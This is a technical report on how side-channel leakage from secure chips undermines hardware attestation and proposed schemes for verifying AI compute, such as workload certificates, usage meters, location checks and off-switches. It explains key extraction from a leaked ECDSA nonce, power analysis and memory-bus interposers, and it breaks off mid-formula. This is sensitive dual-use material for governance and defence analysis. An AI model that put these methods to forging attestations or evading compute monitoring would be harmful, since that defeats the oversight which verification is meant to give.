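# Side-Channel Leakage from Secure Hardware and the Reliability of Attestation and Compute Verification

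## How hardware attestation works and which secrets it rests on

In hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement giving its identity, its firmware version and a fingerprint of the software loaded on it. Someone elsewhere can check the signature to learn about the machine without seeing it. Chip makers built attestation mainly for cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server to analyse patient records hands those records to a machine that another company owns, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read whatever its tenants compute. Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and separated networks, but as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead note in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), these are administrative controls that leave the underlying architecture unchanged.

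A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. Attestation gives the tenant a signed report to confirm that the area exists and holds the right software before sending anything into it. More recently, writers on AI governance, including Gloria Z in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), have looked at whether these reports could also show how a data centre uses its AI chips.

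Attestation depends on a private key inside the chip. Anyone who holds that key can sign any statement, and checking the signature won't reveal the forgery. A working chip leaks information about the data it handles through its power draw, electromagnetic emissions, operation timing and memory traffic. If this leakage exposes the key, a valid signature no longer proves that the chip produced the report.

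### One attestation from start to finish

In hardware attestation, the prover owns the chips and makes claims about them, and the verifier checks those claims. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, adds an endorser, usually the manufacturer, who vouches that the device can produce trustworthy evidence. The steps below follow SEV-SNP, AMD's system for confidential virtual machines (whole virtual machines protected as TEEs), as Asad and colleagues describe it. Other makers' systems differ mostly in names and firmware details.

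The verifier starts by sending a challenge, a fresh random value, so that an operator cannot save a report from when the machine ran the agreed software and present it after switching to something else. The virtual machine passes the challenge to the chip, which copies it into a 64-byte field of the report before signing. A matching value shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier generated the challenge, but the facts in the report may be older, so Birkholz and colleagues call the resulting date rough. The field can also hold the hash of a public key that the virtual machine uses for its encrypted connection, which lets the verifier confirm that the connection ends inside the attested machine and not at another computer.

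By the time the challenge arrives, the chip has already taken its measurement, a cryptographic hash of the loaded software. A hash function turns an input of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same one. The chip builds the measurement as it loads the virtual machine, one 4-kilobyte page of memory at a time. In outline, the running value m after page i is

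mᵢ = SHA-384(mᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(contents of page i), address, page type, permissions)

Each step takes in the result of the previous one, so the final value depends on every measured byte, the location of each page and the order of loading. The chip deliberately excludes the contents of a few pages, such as the page that receives fresh random keys at each launch, because otherwise no two launches would produce the same value. The measurement typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, its operating-system kernel with the start-up files and settings, and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover files that the machine later mounts from disk or code that it downloads.

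On request, the chip then assembles the report, which is about a kilobyte. It contains the measurement, the challenge, the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip, and flags for settings such as debug mode, which would let the operator read the protected memory. The chip signs all of it with its attestation key.

The verifier has probably never dealt with this particular chip, but it knows the manufacturer. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. Certificates can form a chain, in which the manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs one for the chip's key. The verifier should have its own copy of the root certificate from the start, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one during a download.

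The verifier follows the certificates up to the root, consults the manufacturer's list of revoked keys, and checks the signature on the report. These steps establish only that the report comes from genuine AMD hardware. The verifier must still compare the measurement with the expected value, confirm that debug mode is off, reject firmware older than some minimum, and check that its own challenge appears in the right field. To confirm the expected value, someone must build the same software independently and get the same hash, and a single differing timestamp inside a program file changes the hash. If every check passes, the verifier can open a secure channel or, as *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes for Intel's equivalent system, release secrets to the machine, such as the key to an encrypted data set.

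### What a valid report proves

An attestation report that passes verification establishes that it was signed with a key the manufacturer certified, that the platform had a certain firmware version, that certain bytes were loaded into the virtual machine at launch, and that the virtual machine supplied certain data when it requested the report. People usually shorten the first item to "a genuine chip signed this", which is equivalent only while the key stays inside the chip.

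The measurement only identifies the software. A program with a back door still gets an accurate measurement, so the verifier has to know from another source whether the program is acceptable. The measurement can also be incomplete, because a setting or environment variable outside the hash can change what the measured program does. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised this problem. The measurement describes the software's starting state, so it doesn't change if an intruder breaks in later. *SinClave* (2023) makes the same point about Intel's enclaves (small protected programs), whose reports show them as they were at initialisation.

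The attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. An AMD report includes a chip identifier, but none of the fields that the chip itself fills in records a building or country. Cloud companies that don't want to expose individual chips can use a different signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, whose certificate omits the identifier.

An attestation report on one virtual machine also does not cover other machines, or anything else running on the same machine. Gloria Z gives the example of an operator who runs approved software in one confidential virtual machine, obtains clean, accurate reports for it, and starts a second one on the same hardware to do something else. A verifier who wants to know everything a data centre does needs a way to count machines and workloads, which attestation of one virtual machine does not provide.

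### The keys behind the signature

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects enclaves, and its newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects whole virtual machines. TDX reports still pass through SGX.

According to *SinClave*, Intel burns two secrets into the die of an SGX processor at the factory. Intel generates the provisioning secret and keeps a copy, while the processor generates the seal key, which Intel does not know. Attestation also relies on the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which Intel defines as unique to the processor package or platform, its hardware security version and the version of the Provisioning Certification Enclave. Only this enclave may use the PCK, and according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), it derives the key with a processor instruction whose output depends on the individual package and its security version. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that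 the processors in a Xeon server also negotiate shared platform keys, and that the server's owner sends these, encrypted, to an Intel registration service, which uses them to produce the PCK's certificate.

A separate program, the quoting enclave, signs reports about customers' software with its own attestation key rather than with the PCK. It generates this key itself, and the Provisioning Certification Enclave signs the public half with the PCK. When a virtual machine requests a report, the processor's TDX module produces one with a message authentication code, a checksum that only a holder of the right secret key can compute. This code can be checked only on the same machine. The quoting enclave checks it and then signs the report, as *SoK* (2025) sets out. The signed report, which Intel calls a quote, goes to the verifier with the certificates that link the attestation key through the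 PCK to Intel.

The quoting enclave is an SGX enclave that runs on the main processor cores and keeps its data in the same encrypted memory as customers' enclaves. The isolation that the report is supposed to certify also protects the key that signs it. A weakness in SGX therefore affects TDX, even for a customer who has never used SGX.

AMD uses a small, separate processor on the same die, the AMD Secure Processor, to hold the keys and sign the reports. Software on the main cores cannot read this processor's internal state, whatever its privileges. AMD fuses a secret into each chip at manufacture. The chip derives its attestation key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from this secret and the current firmware versions, using a one-way calculation meant to prevent anyone with an old version's key from working out a newer one. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK)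 Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key, signs the VCEK's certificate, and the AMD Root Key for that product line signs the intermediate key's certificate.

According to that specification, AMD stores no VCEK certificates. Its server generates each one on request, even for firmware versions that do not exist yet, so that customers can prepare for updates. This suggests that AMD retains enough key material to recompute every chip's keys, much as Intel retains the provisioning secret. If so, a secret could leak from the manufacturer as well as from the chip's fuses. Gloria Z finds the origin of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept, because anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify one, can produce valid reports without owning the chip.

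| Secret | Where it is | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel attestation key | Quoting enclave | Sign quotes with any content in that machine's name |
| Intel PCK | Provisioning Certification Enclave | Certify a new attestation key and sign quotes with that |
| AMD VCEK | AMD Secure Processor | Sign reports in that chip's name for one firmware version |
| AMD fused secret | Fuses on the die | Compute that chip's VCEK for every firmware version |
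| Manufacturer's certificate-signing keys | Held by the manufacturer | Certify keys for chips that do not exist |

### Four ways to reach a secret

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about the secret data it handles. The attacker only observes the chip during normal operation. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip, for example by lowering its supply voltage at a critical moment, to cause an error they can exploit. Invasive probing means opening the package and reading the circuit directly. The most familiar attacks exploit software bugs, such as a missing check, and require no physical measurement or tampering.

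Some attacks do not fit neatly into one category. Plundervolt, an attack on Intel processors, caused voltage faults through a power-management interface that software could reach, so it was a fault attack that required no physical access. Gloria Z groups it with side channels, although it worked by making the processor err. An interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory, is also hard to classify. It needs physical access, and Asad and colleagues list it among invasive attacks, but nobody has to open the chip, and an interposer that only records traffic exploits a side channel.

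The distinction between these routes matters because their remedies differ. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the fused root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. The attack exploited firmware and hardware design errors that measures against electrical leakage would not have corrected. A manufacturer can often fix a bug with an update, as AMD did for the first step of this attack. An update cannot change how much current a transistor draws, although new firmware can sometimes make the current reveal less.

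Manufacturers do not promise to stop every kind of attack. According to Asad and colleagues, the SEV-SNP threat model excludes side channels, invasive physical attacks and bugs in the customer's own software. It assumes that the cloud company might attack through the hypervisor it operates, but will not physically tamper with the processors it hosts. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital renting from a large provider with a reputation to lose, but seems much less so when the owner of the building is the party under suspicion. Birkholz and colleagues draw a related distinction between levels of protection for attestation keys. They give a TEE as an example for a moderately protected system, and reserve specialised hardware that guards against chip opening, glitches, radio emissions and power analysis for a highly protected one.

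### Why a running chip leaks

A processor represents data as voltages on wires, and changing a voltage takes energy. When a register holding eight zeros receives eight ones, eight wires change state, which draws slightly more current than when it receives seven zeros and a one and only one wire changes. This difference can be measured on the chip's supply line or picked up by a nearby antenna, because a changing current produces a changing electromagnetic field. A program's running time can also leak information, because the program may take a different branch depending on a secret bit, or may find its data in fast on-chip memory at one moment and have to fetch it from slower outside memory the next. Encryption hides the content of what goes to outside memory, but not when it goes or to which address. These leaks are not defects in the usual sense, since every chip draws current and takes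 time to compute. Engineers can weaken the link between the secret and the observable effect, or bury it in noise. In practice, security depends on how much leakage remains and how many recordings an attacker can collect.

### How one leaked number gives away the key

For attestation, very little needs to leak. Both Intel and AMD sign with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). To sign a report, the chip computes

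s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here d is the private key and h is the hash of the report, written as a number. The signature nonce k is a secret number that the chip generates for each signature and should never reuse. (It is unrelated to the verifier's challenge, which is public and also called a nonce.) The chip computes r from k using elliptic curve arithmetic. The modulus n is a fixed public number, and "mod n" means taking the remainder after division by n. The signature is the pair r and s.

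An outsider who sees the report and its signature thus knows s, h, r and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d. Collecting more signatures does not help by itself, since every new equation brings a new k with it. But suppose a side channel reveals k for a single signature. Multiplying both sides by k gives s·k = h + r·d, and so

d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

Small numbers make it concrete. Let n = 19, d = 7, k = 5, r = 3 and h = 4. The value of r is simply chosen for the example; a real signer would compute it from k on a curve. The signer first works out h + r·d = 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves 6 when divided by 19. Dividing by k means multiplying by the number whose product with 5 leaves remainder 1. That number is 4, because 5 × 4 = 20. So s is the remainder of 4 × 6 = 24, which is 5. An attacker who has learned that k was 5 now computes s·k = 25, takes away h to get 21, and divides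 by r:

d = (25 − 4)/3 = 7

In AMD's version, n is a 384-bit number, far too large for anyone to guess k or d. But the algebra is the same, and an ordinary computer can do it instantly.

Even if the private key d never leaks directly, the machine's owner can compute it after recovering k from a single signing. Each k exists for only a fraction of a second, but the owner can choose when to measure it, because a virtual machine can request a report at any time and each request makes the chip sign again with a new k. With d, the owner can write a report containing whatever measurement the verifier expects, insert the current challenge, and sign it on any laptop with a k of their own. The manufacturer's certificate for the key is genuine, so every check passes unless the manufacturer has already revoked it.

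## Deciding what a compute-verification scheme depends on and who can attack it

An operator who has extracted a chip's attestation key can sign any statement as that chip. How much this matters depends on the scheme, because some proposals for verifying how AI chips are used need the chip to sign statements, while others only need it to check them.

We can compare the proposals using one example. Suppose two rival states have agreed to restrict the training of new AI models. One of them declares a data centre with 10,000 accelerators (chips built for AI computation), each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Its operator must show the other state that the chips run only declared inference, meaning they answer queries with finished models the operator has declared and do no training.

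Together the chips can perform 10¹⁹ operations a second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification mechanisms for AI agreements, notes that a limit can apply either to the total number of operations or to processing speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example of each. US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second, ten times the capacity of this data centre. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At full speed, the data centre could perform that many in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40 per cent of full speed, it would take about four weeks.

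The operator would not need the whole building for this. A thousand of the chips could finish in 116 days at full speed, whereas a hundred would need more than three years. The verifier can therefore tolerate some doubt about a hundred chips, but not about a thousand chips for several months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set a similar scope in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which considers thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months. They want the verifier to confirm that declared uses are accurate, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that the state has no hidden data centres. The example here leaves out hidden data centres. Within the declared building, the operator could report a training run as inference or not report it at all.

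### What each proposal keeps inside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, which are signed records of what chips ran. An operator loading a job states whether it is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the data and the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). System software that the verifier trusts compares these claims with the code and the data moving through the cluster, and the chip signs a certificate recording the result. Checking only what enters and leaves the cluster would not be enough, because an operator could disguise newly trained weights as ordinary output.

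The operator could also delete a certificate it wanted to hide. To prevent this, the chips could keep a protected count of the certificates they have issued, or each certificate could state how much computation it covers. The 10,000 accelerators have 240,000 chip-hours a day, so if the inference certificates add up to 200,000, the operator has to account for the other 40,000. The UK AI Security Institute has already used chips' confidential-computing features to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. But Ansari judges that workload attestation on accelerators still needs research and development to meet the standard governance would require.

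A usage meter records only quantities. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that counts clock cycles or some other indicator of activity and signs the count with its own private key. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them weak against a determined adversary, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. A total also doesn't show what the operations were for, since an accelerator can be as busy answering queries as training a model. Power use and network traffic can help software distinguish the two. Ansari cites 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, but only in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their workloads.

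For attested location, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. The owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look further away, and the verifier can treat it as suspicious. The timing no longer shows where the original chip is if the owner can read its key and load it onto a second chip, which then answers from the permitted place while the original works elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the method needs private keys that chip owners cannot read.

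Location checks have come closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The same article reports that Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its tracking technology. By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Act would also accept site inspections or sworn statements in place of a signal from the chip, and would not let anyone disable a diverted processor. Representative Bill Foster,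 one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting, a scheme that would depend on secrets in a different way.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed licence for a certain amount of computation and slows down or stops once it has used that up. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, the issuer signs each licence with a private key that only it holds, and the chip stores the matching public key. A serial number stops the owner from using a licence twice, and a device number stops them from using it on another chip. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks certain processor functions when the customer buys a licence.

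*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but necessary step, such as routing data. It starts with an allowance of zero, sends out a fresh random number, and increases the allowance only when it receives a licence signed for that number. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and the block stops when none is left. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about half a per cent of a chip the size of an H100.

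Two further proposals combine these elements. O'Gara and colleagues discuss capping the number of chips that can work together, since frontier training needs many tightly connected accelerators. Each chip would prove its identity to the others before exchanging data. A few compromised chips could do disproportionate harm, because operators can split training between groups of chips that exchange only averaged results, and the compromised chips could pass these results between groups that are supposed to be separate. Baker and colleagues consider locking accelerators so that they would not run a workload that breaks the agreement. One way to do this is for the chip to report what it has run in workload certificates, and for the verifier to issue the next licence only if the certificates are in order.

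| Proposal | Secret inside the chip | Shared or unique | What its loss would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificate | Private key that signs certificates | Unique to the chip | False certificates that describe training as inference |
| Usage meter | Private key that signs readings | Unique to the chip | Signed readings with any figure in them |
| Attested location | Private key that signs replies | Unique to the chip | A second chip answering in place of one that has moved |
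| Cap on cluster size | Private key that proves identity to other chips | Unique to the chip | Unauthorised chips joining under a genuine identity |
| Offline licence or off-switch with a public key | None | Not applicable | Nothing on the chip to lose; theft of the issuer's key would license every chip that accepts it |
| Off-switch with a stored secret | Symmetric key or random bits | Unique to the block if built as Petrie advises, with a copy at the authoriser | Home-made licences for that block |
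| Compliance lock based on certificates | Private key that signs certificates | Unique to the chip | Genuine licences in exchange for false certificates |

### Chips that sign and chips that check

To sign a report, a chip computes with its private key and a signature nonce, and both can leak. To check a licence, it computes with the licence, the licence's signature and the issuer's public key. The owner supplies the licence and can look up the public key, so even a perfect recording of the chip's power draw would reveal only what the owner already had. Each of Petrie's blocks also sends out a random number, which isn't secret but has to differ every time so that old licences don't work.

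If every chip only checks, the verifier learns nothing from the chips. A chip's message is evidence only if an impostor could not have produced it, so the chip must hold something the impostor lacks. In the example, licences could limit the 10,000 accelerators to the amount of computation the declared inference needs, but the operator could still use it for training. To show what the chips run, the operator needs either signed evidence from them or outside evidence, such as power readings or records of network traffic.

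A compliance lock has the same weakness as the certificates it relies on. Even if the licence check is sound, the verifier decides whether to issue a licence based on what the chip has signed.

### The off-switch against its own list of attacks

Petrie lists ten attacks on the off-switch, seven on the chip and three on the systems around it. One of the seven extracts secrets through probing, power monitoring or electromagnetic emissions. He answers that a chip with only a public key has "no secret to extract", which is correct for the main design.

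The other six attacks on the chip do not need a secret. An owner might reuse licences, or run a workload along paths that no block controls. A voltage or laser fault might make a block accept a bad licence. An attacker might remove the check with a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits at microscopic scale. Someone in the supply chain might add a back door, and a mathematical advance might break the signature algorithm.

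Petrie relies on having many blocks on each chip to protect against faults and rewiring. Defeating one block gives an attacker control of only that block, and Petrie expects that they would have to disable most of a chip's blocks to use the chip. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, freeing the thousand accelerators that could carry out the hidden training run would require defeating more than five million blocks. This estimate doesn't hold if one flaw opens every block at once, so Petrie wants several different block designs on each chip.

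Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block leaves room for proper defences such as fault detectors and masking, which splits secret values into random shares. Masking protects secrets, so a block with only a public key does not need it. Ansari's objection is stronger for fault detectors, because a fault in the licence check works just as well on a chip with no secrets, and power measurements could help the attacker time it. Petrie's remedy is to randomise when each block performs its checks.

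Even if the chips hold no secret, the scheme still depends on the authoriser's private key. Anyone who steals that key can issue unlimited licences, which would do far more damage than extracting the key of a single chip. To reduce this risk, Petrie suggests certified security modules, signatures that need several independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips. The authoriser can guard a few security modules of its own better than it can guard 10,000 chips in a rival's building. But Petrie would also wire the public keys permanently into the chips' circuits to prevent anyone from reconfiguring them, so if a private key were stolen, the authoriser could not replace the matching public key in existing chips.

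Some of Petrie's backup designs put secrets back on the chip. Quantum computers might one day break common public-key signatures, so he would add blocks that share a 256-bit symmetric key with the authoriser. Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 random bits, the authoriser keeps a copy, and a valid licence must contain the 50 bits at positions the block picks at random. Each licence therefore reveals some of the secret. After about 100 licences over five years, an observer has seen up to 5,000 of the bits and knows, on average, 25 of the next 50. Guessing the other 25 takes about 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt a second. An attacker who learned the stored bits through leakage would not need to guess.

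Power analysis could work against these extra blocks, but they do not weaken the public-key blocks beside them, since the owner has to defeat both kinds. Power analysis could also work against an extension that Petrie mentions in passing, in which each block cryptographically attests to the computations it has allowed, contributing to an audit log. Every block would then need a secret key, so his answer to secret extraction would no longer apply.

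According to Ansari, no one has yet built a working prototype of a hardware off-switch. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. An agreement reached before then would have to work with accelerators designed for cloud customers.

### When the owner of the chips is the suspect

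In ordinary cloud use, a TEE separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). These parties usually have contracts with one another and good commercial reasons to honor them.

The operator in the example has much weaker reasons to comply. It owns the chips and the building, and its government may want it to cheat. It can take accelerators out of the racks, keep spares to practise on, and measure a single chip for months. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much work on chip security has aimed to protect users, but when AI chips are monitored, the users themselves are possible attackers.

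They use a scale of adversarial contexts from Onni Aarne and colleagues. In minimally adversarial contexts, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In covertly adversarial contexts, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In openly adversarial contexts, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are caught. The example is covertly adversarial because the operator gains from a forged report only while the other state believes it.

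Chip makers do not claim to protect against such an owner. In autumn 2025, two research teams showed that an interposer on the memory bus could defeat the protections of Intel and AMD server processors. Intel acknowledged that these methods could reach SGX attestation keys, but said they were outside the scope of its memory encryption, and cited a 2021 publication in which it had already stated this limit. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. When one of the teams extended its attack to newer servers, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the company's position had not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

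The researchers reply that people use these chips as if the guarantee were wider. *TEE.fail*, the website of the team from Georgia Tech and Purdue, describes TEEs as promising privacy and integrity to people whose data sit on remote servers they do not control. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the other attack, quotes Jo Van Bulck's warning that even limited physical access to a server's motherboard is enough for an attack. Some blockchain networks had relied on SGX machines for confidentiality, including Phala Network and Secret Network, which The Hacker News (2025) lists as possible targets. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes the researchers' advice to such networks not to let arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes.

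Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that outside users must trust the cloud provider to prevent physical attacks, yet the attestation report does not identify the provider. They propose adding the provider's identity to the report, which helps only if the user trusts that provider.

Intel and AMD did publish the limits of their products, and some deployments went beyond them. The dispute hardly matters to a verifier facing a rival's data centre, because neither company promises that the keys will stay secret from an owner who attaches hardware to the memory bus. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand the physical protection of the platform, which in the example is provided by the suspect.

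### How capable an attacker to plan for

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial firms trying to avoid licence costs or reporting would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques such as signed firmware can address.
- Well-resourced groups outside government could add power and electromagnetic measurements or voltage faults, using equipment that anyone can buy.
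- States have semiconductor laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. They could also compromise the supply chain and put a back door into a whole production run.

The main adversary Petrie considers is in the middle tier, a covert private project with a billion-dollar budget. He treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as the more ambitious case. The operator in the example may be backed by a state's laboratories and still need to keep its work secret.

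Ansari thinks hardware need not withstand everything a state can do, because probing or editing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible, and an attack only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. This approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating rather than try to make it physically impossible.

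This argument works well for attacks that open or alter the chip, but less well for side channels. A probe or antenna outside a running accelerator need not leave a mark on it, so an inspector who examined the chip afterwards might find nothing. The evidence would have to come from seals, cameras or enclosures controlled by somebody other than the operator. The cost of editing circuits is also a poor guide to the cost of extracting keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the bus attack on recent Intel servers at about 15 minutes, and at that rate a thousand servers would take 250 hours. Accelerators may be much harder to attack, but a verifier would need measurements to know that.

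### Why AI chips are hard to trust

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and listed six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips. The first is a mixed track record. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' protections, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some products have improved. For example, jailbreaking an up-to-date iPhone is much harder now than a decade ago.

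Security practices are the next obstacle. Manufacturers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia's accelerators handle security on a broader-purpose processor, which is harder to protect than a dedicated security module. Several of the experts recommended such modules, though one of them also said that the security community had broken every one it had obtained.

The remaining four obstacles are inherent in the technology or the setting. Security features often slow chips down, and customers buy accelerators for speed. The verifier may not trust the companies that design and make the chips. The owner controls the chips' surroundings. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million accelerators, about as many as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Replacing the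 10,000 in the example would cost $300 million.

Leakage combines the last two obstacles, because the owner decides how closely to measure the chip, and much of what a circuit leaks is set during manufacturing. Security is even harder to improve when the same chip does the work and verifies it, since changing the security features can delay the whole accelerator.

Between rivals, an untrusted supply chain can also let an attacker produce valid attestations without using side channels. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the hardware vendor manages the keys by default in TEE-based systems. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the protocol's design would not prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid attestations. If the state in the example designs its own accelerators, the operator may be able to get certified keys from a domestic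 company instead of extracting them.

If the accelerators come from the verifier's country, the operator has to extract the keys itself. The operator also has a reason to distrust the chips, because their designer can normally sign firmware updates for them. Baker and colleagues suggest generating keys securely, revoking stolen ones, and dismantling a random sample of chips to compare the circuits with the agreed design. Dismantling could reveal an added circuit, but it would not show whether someone at the factory had kept a copy of the keys.

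## Leakage through power use and electromagnetic emissions

A chip's current draw and electromagnetic field vary with the data it is handling. An operator who owns the chips can record both for as long as they like. Researchers have used such recordings to extract keys from smart cards, phones and certified security chips. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on the attestation key of a current server processor, so a verifier has to judge how far the results from smaller chips apply to server processors.

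### Why power depends on data

A chip draws extra current when its wires change voltage. Raising a wire of capacitance C to the supply voltage V takes CV² of energy from the supply, while a wire that keeps its value takes almost none.

Attackers rarely know a chip's exact layout, so they predict its current with a simple model in which a number takes more current to handle if it has a higher Hamming weight, the count of ones in its binary form. The byte 11111110, for example, has a Hamming weight of 7. This model is roughly right if all the wires were at zero beforehand. If they held some other value, the number of bits that change (the Hamming distance) gives a better prediction. Real circuits follow neither rule exactly, but most of the attacks below only need a prediction that is right on average.

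A trace is one recording of the chip during one operation. Sampling for one millisecond at five million samples a second gives a trace of 5,000 points. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) noted that equipment that took 20 million samples a second already cost less than $400.

### Reading a secret from one trace

In simple power analysis, the attacker reads the secret from the shape of one or a few power traces. Kocher and colleagues recorded the power use of a smart card running DES, an older encryption standard, and could see all 16 rounds of the cipher in one trace. At higher resolution, they could tell whether the program had taken a jump.

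A power or electromagnetic trace can reveal a secret when the sequence of operations depends on it. To produce r in an ECDSA signature, for example, the chip multiplies a fixed point on the curve by the signature nonce k. The simplest method doubles a running value for each bit of k and performs an addition only when the bit is 1. If doublings and additions look different in the trace, an attacker can read k from a single recording, but they must know the algorithm well enough to recognise its steps.

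Designers can usually prevent this by making the chip perform the same operations whatever the secret is, which also stops many timing attacks. But as Nagpal (2024) points out in lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, this does not stop power analysis in general, because the same operations still handle different numbers.

### Averaging many traces

Differential power analysis, which Kocher and colleagues introduced, detects differences too small to see in a single power trace. The attacker records traces of many encryptions made with the same key, along with each encryption's input or output. They then guess a small part of the key. For each trace, they calculate one bit that the chip would have handled if the guess were right, and they sort the traces into two groups by that bit.

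If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random, so the two groups have nearly the same average. If it is right, one group contains the traces in which the chip handled a 1, and its average differs from the other group's at the moment the chip handled that bit. In the smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured, this difference was about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the ordinary variation between readings. The difference was clearly visible after 1,000 traces.

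Differential power analysis requires a constant key and known inputs or outputs. The attacker needs little or no knowledge of how the chip carries out the cipher, because averaging the power measurements shows where the leak is. Kocher and colleagues had used power analysis to extract keys from almost 50 products by the time they published.

### Finding one AES key byte by correlation

In *An Operation-Based Metric for CPA Resistance*, Pan, den Hartog and de Vink describe correlation power analysis as a form of differential power analysis that uses the Hamming weight and the correlation coefficient. It uses a whole byte at a time, whereas the original form of differential power analysis sorted traces by a single bit.

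The standard example is AES, the cipher that AMD's server processors use to encrypt memory. AES begins by combining each input byte p with a key byte k through XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. It then looks the result up in a fixed public table, S. Georgia Tech's teaching slides give an example with 1,000 traces in which the target is the output, S(p XOR k). The attacker knows p and S, so the only unknown is k, which has 256 possible values.

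Suppose the key byte is 9 and the attacker has five traces, with input bytes 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5. For each guess at the key byte, they calculate the table output for every input and count its ones to get the Hamming weight. The measurements below are invented, but the Hamming weights come from the real AES table.

| Input byte p | Predicted weight if k = 9 | Predicted weight if k = 0 | Measured power |
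|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 16 |

The correlation coefficient measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 for a perfect match, and close to 0 for unrelated lists if they are long enough. Writing hᵢ for the predicted weights, tᵢ for the measurements, and h̄ and t̄ for their averages, the formula is

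r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

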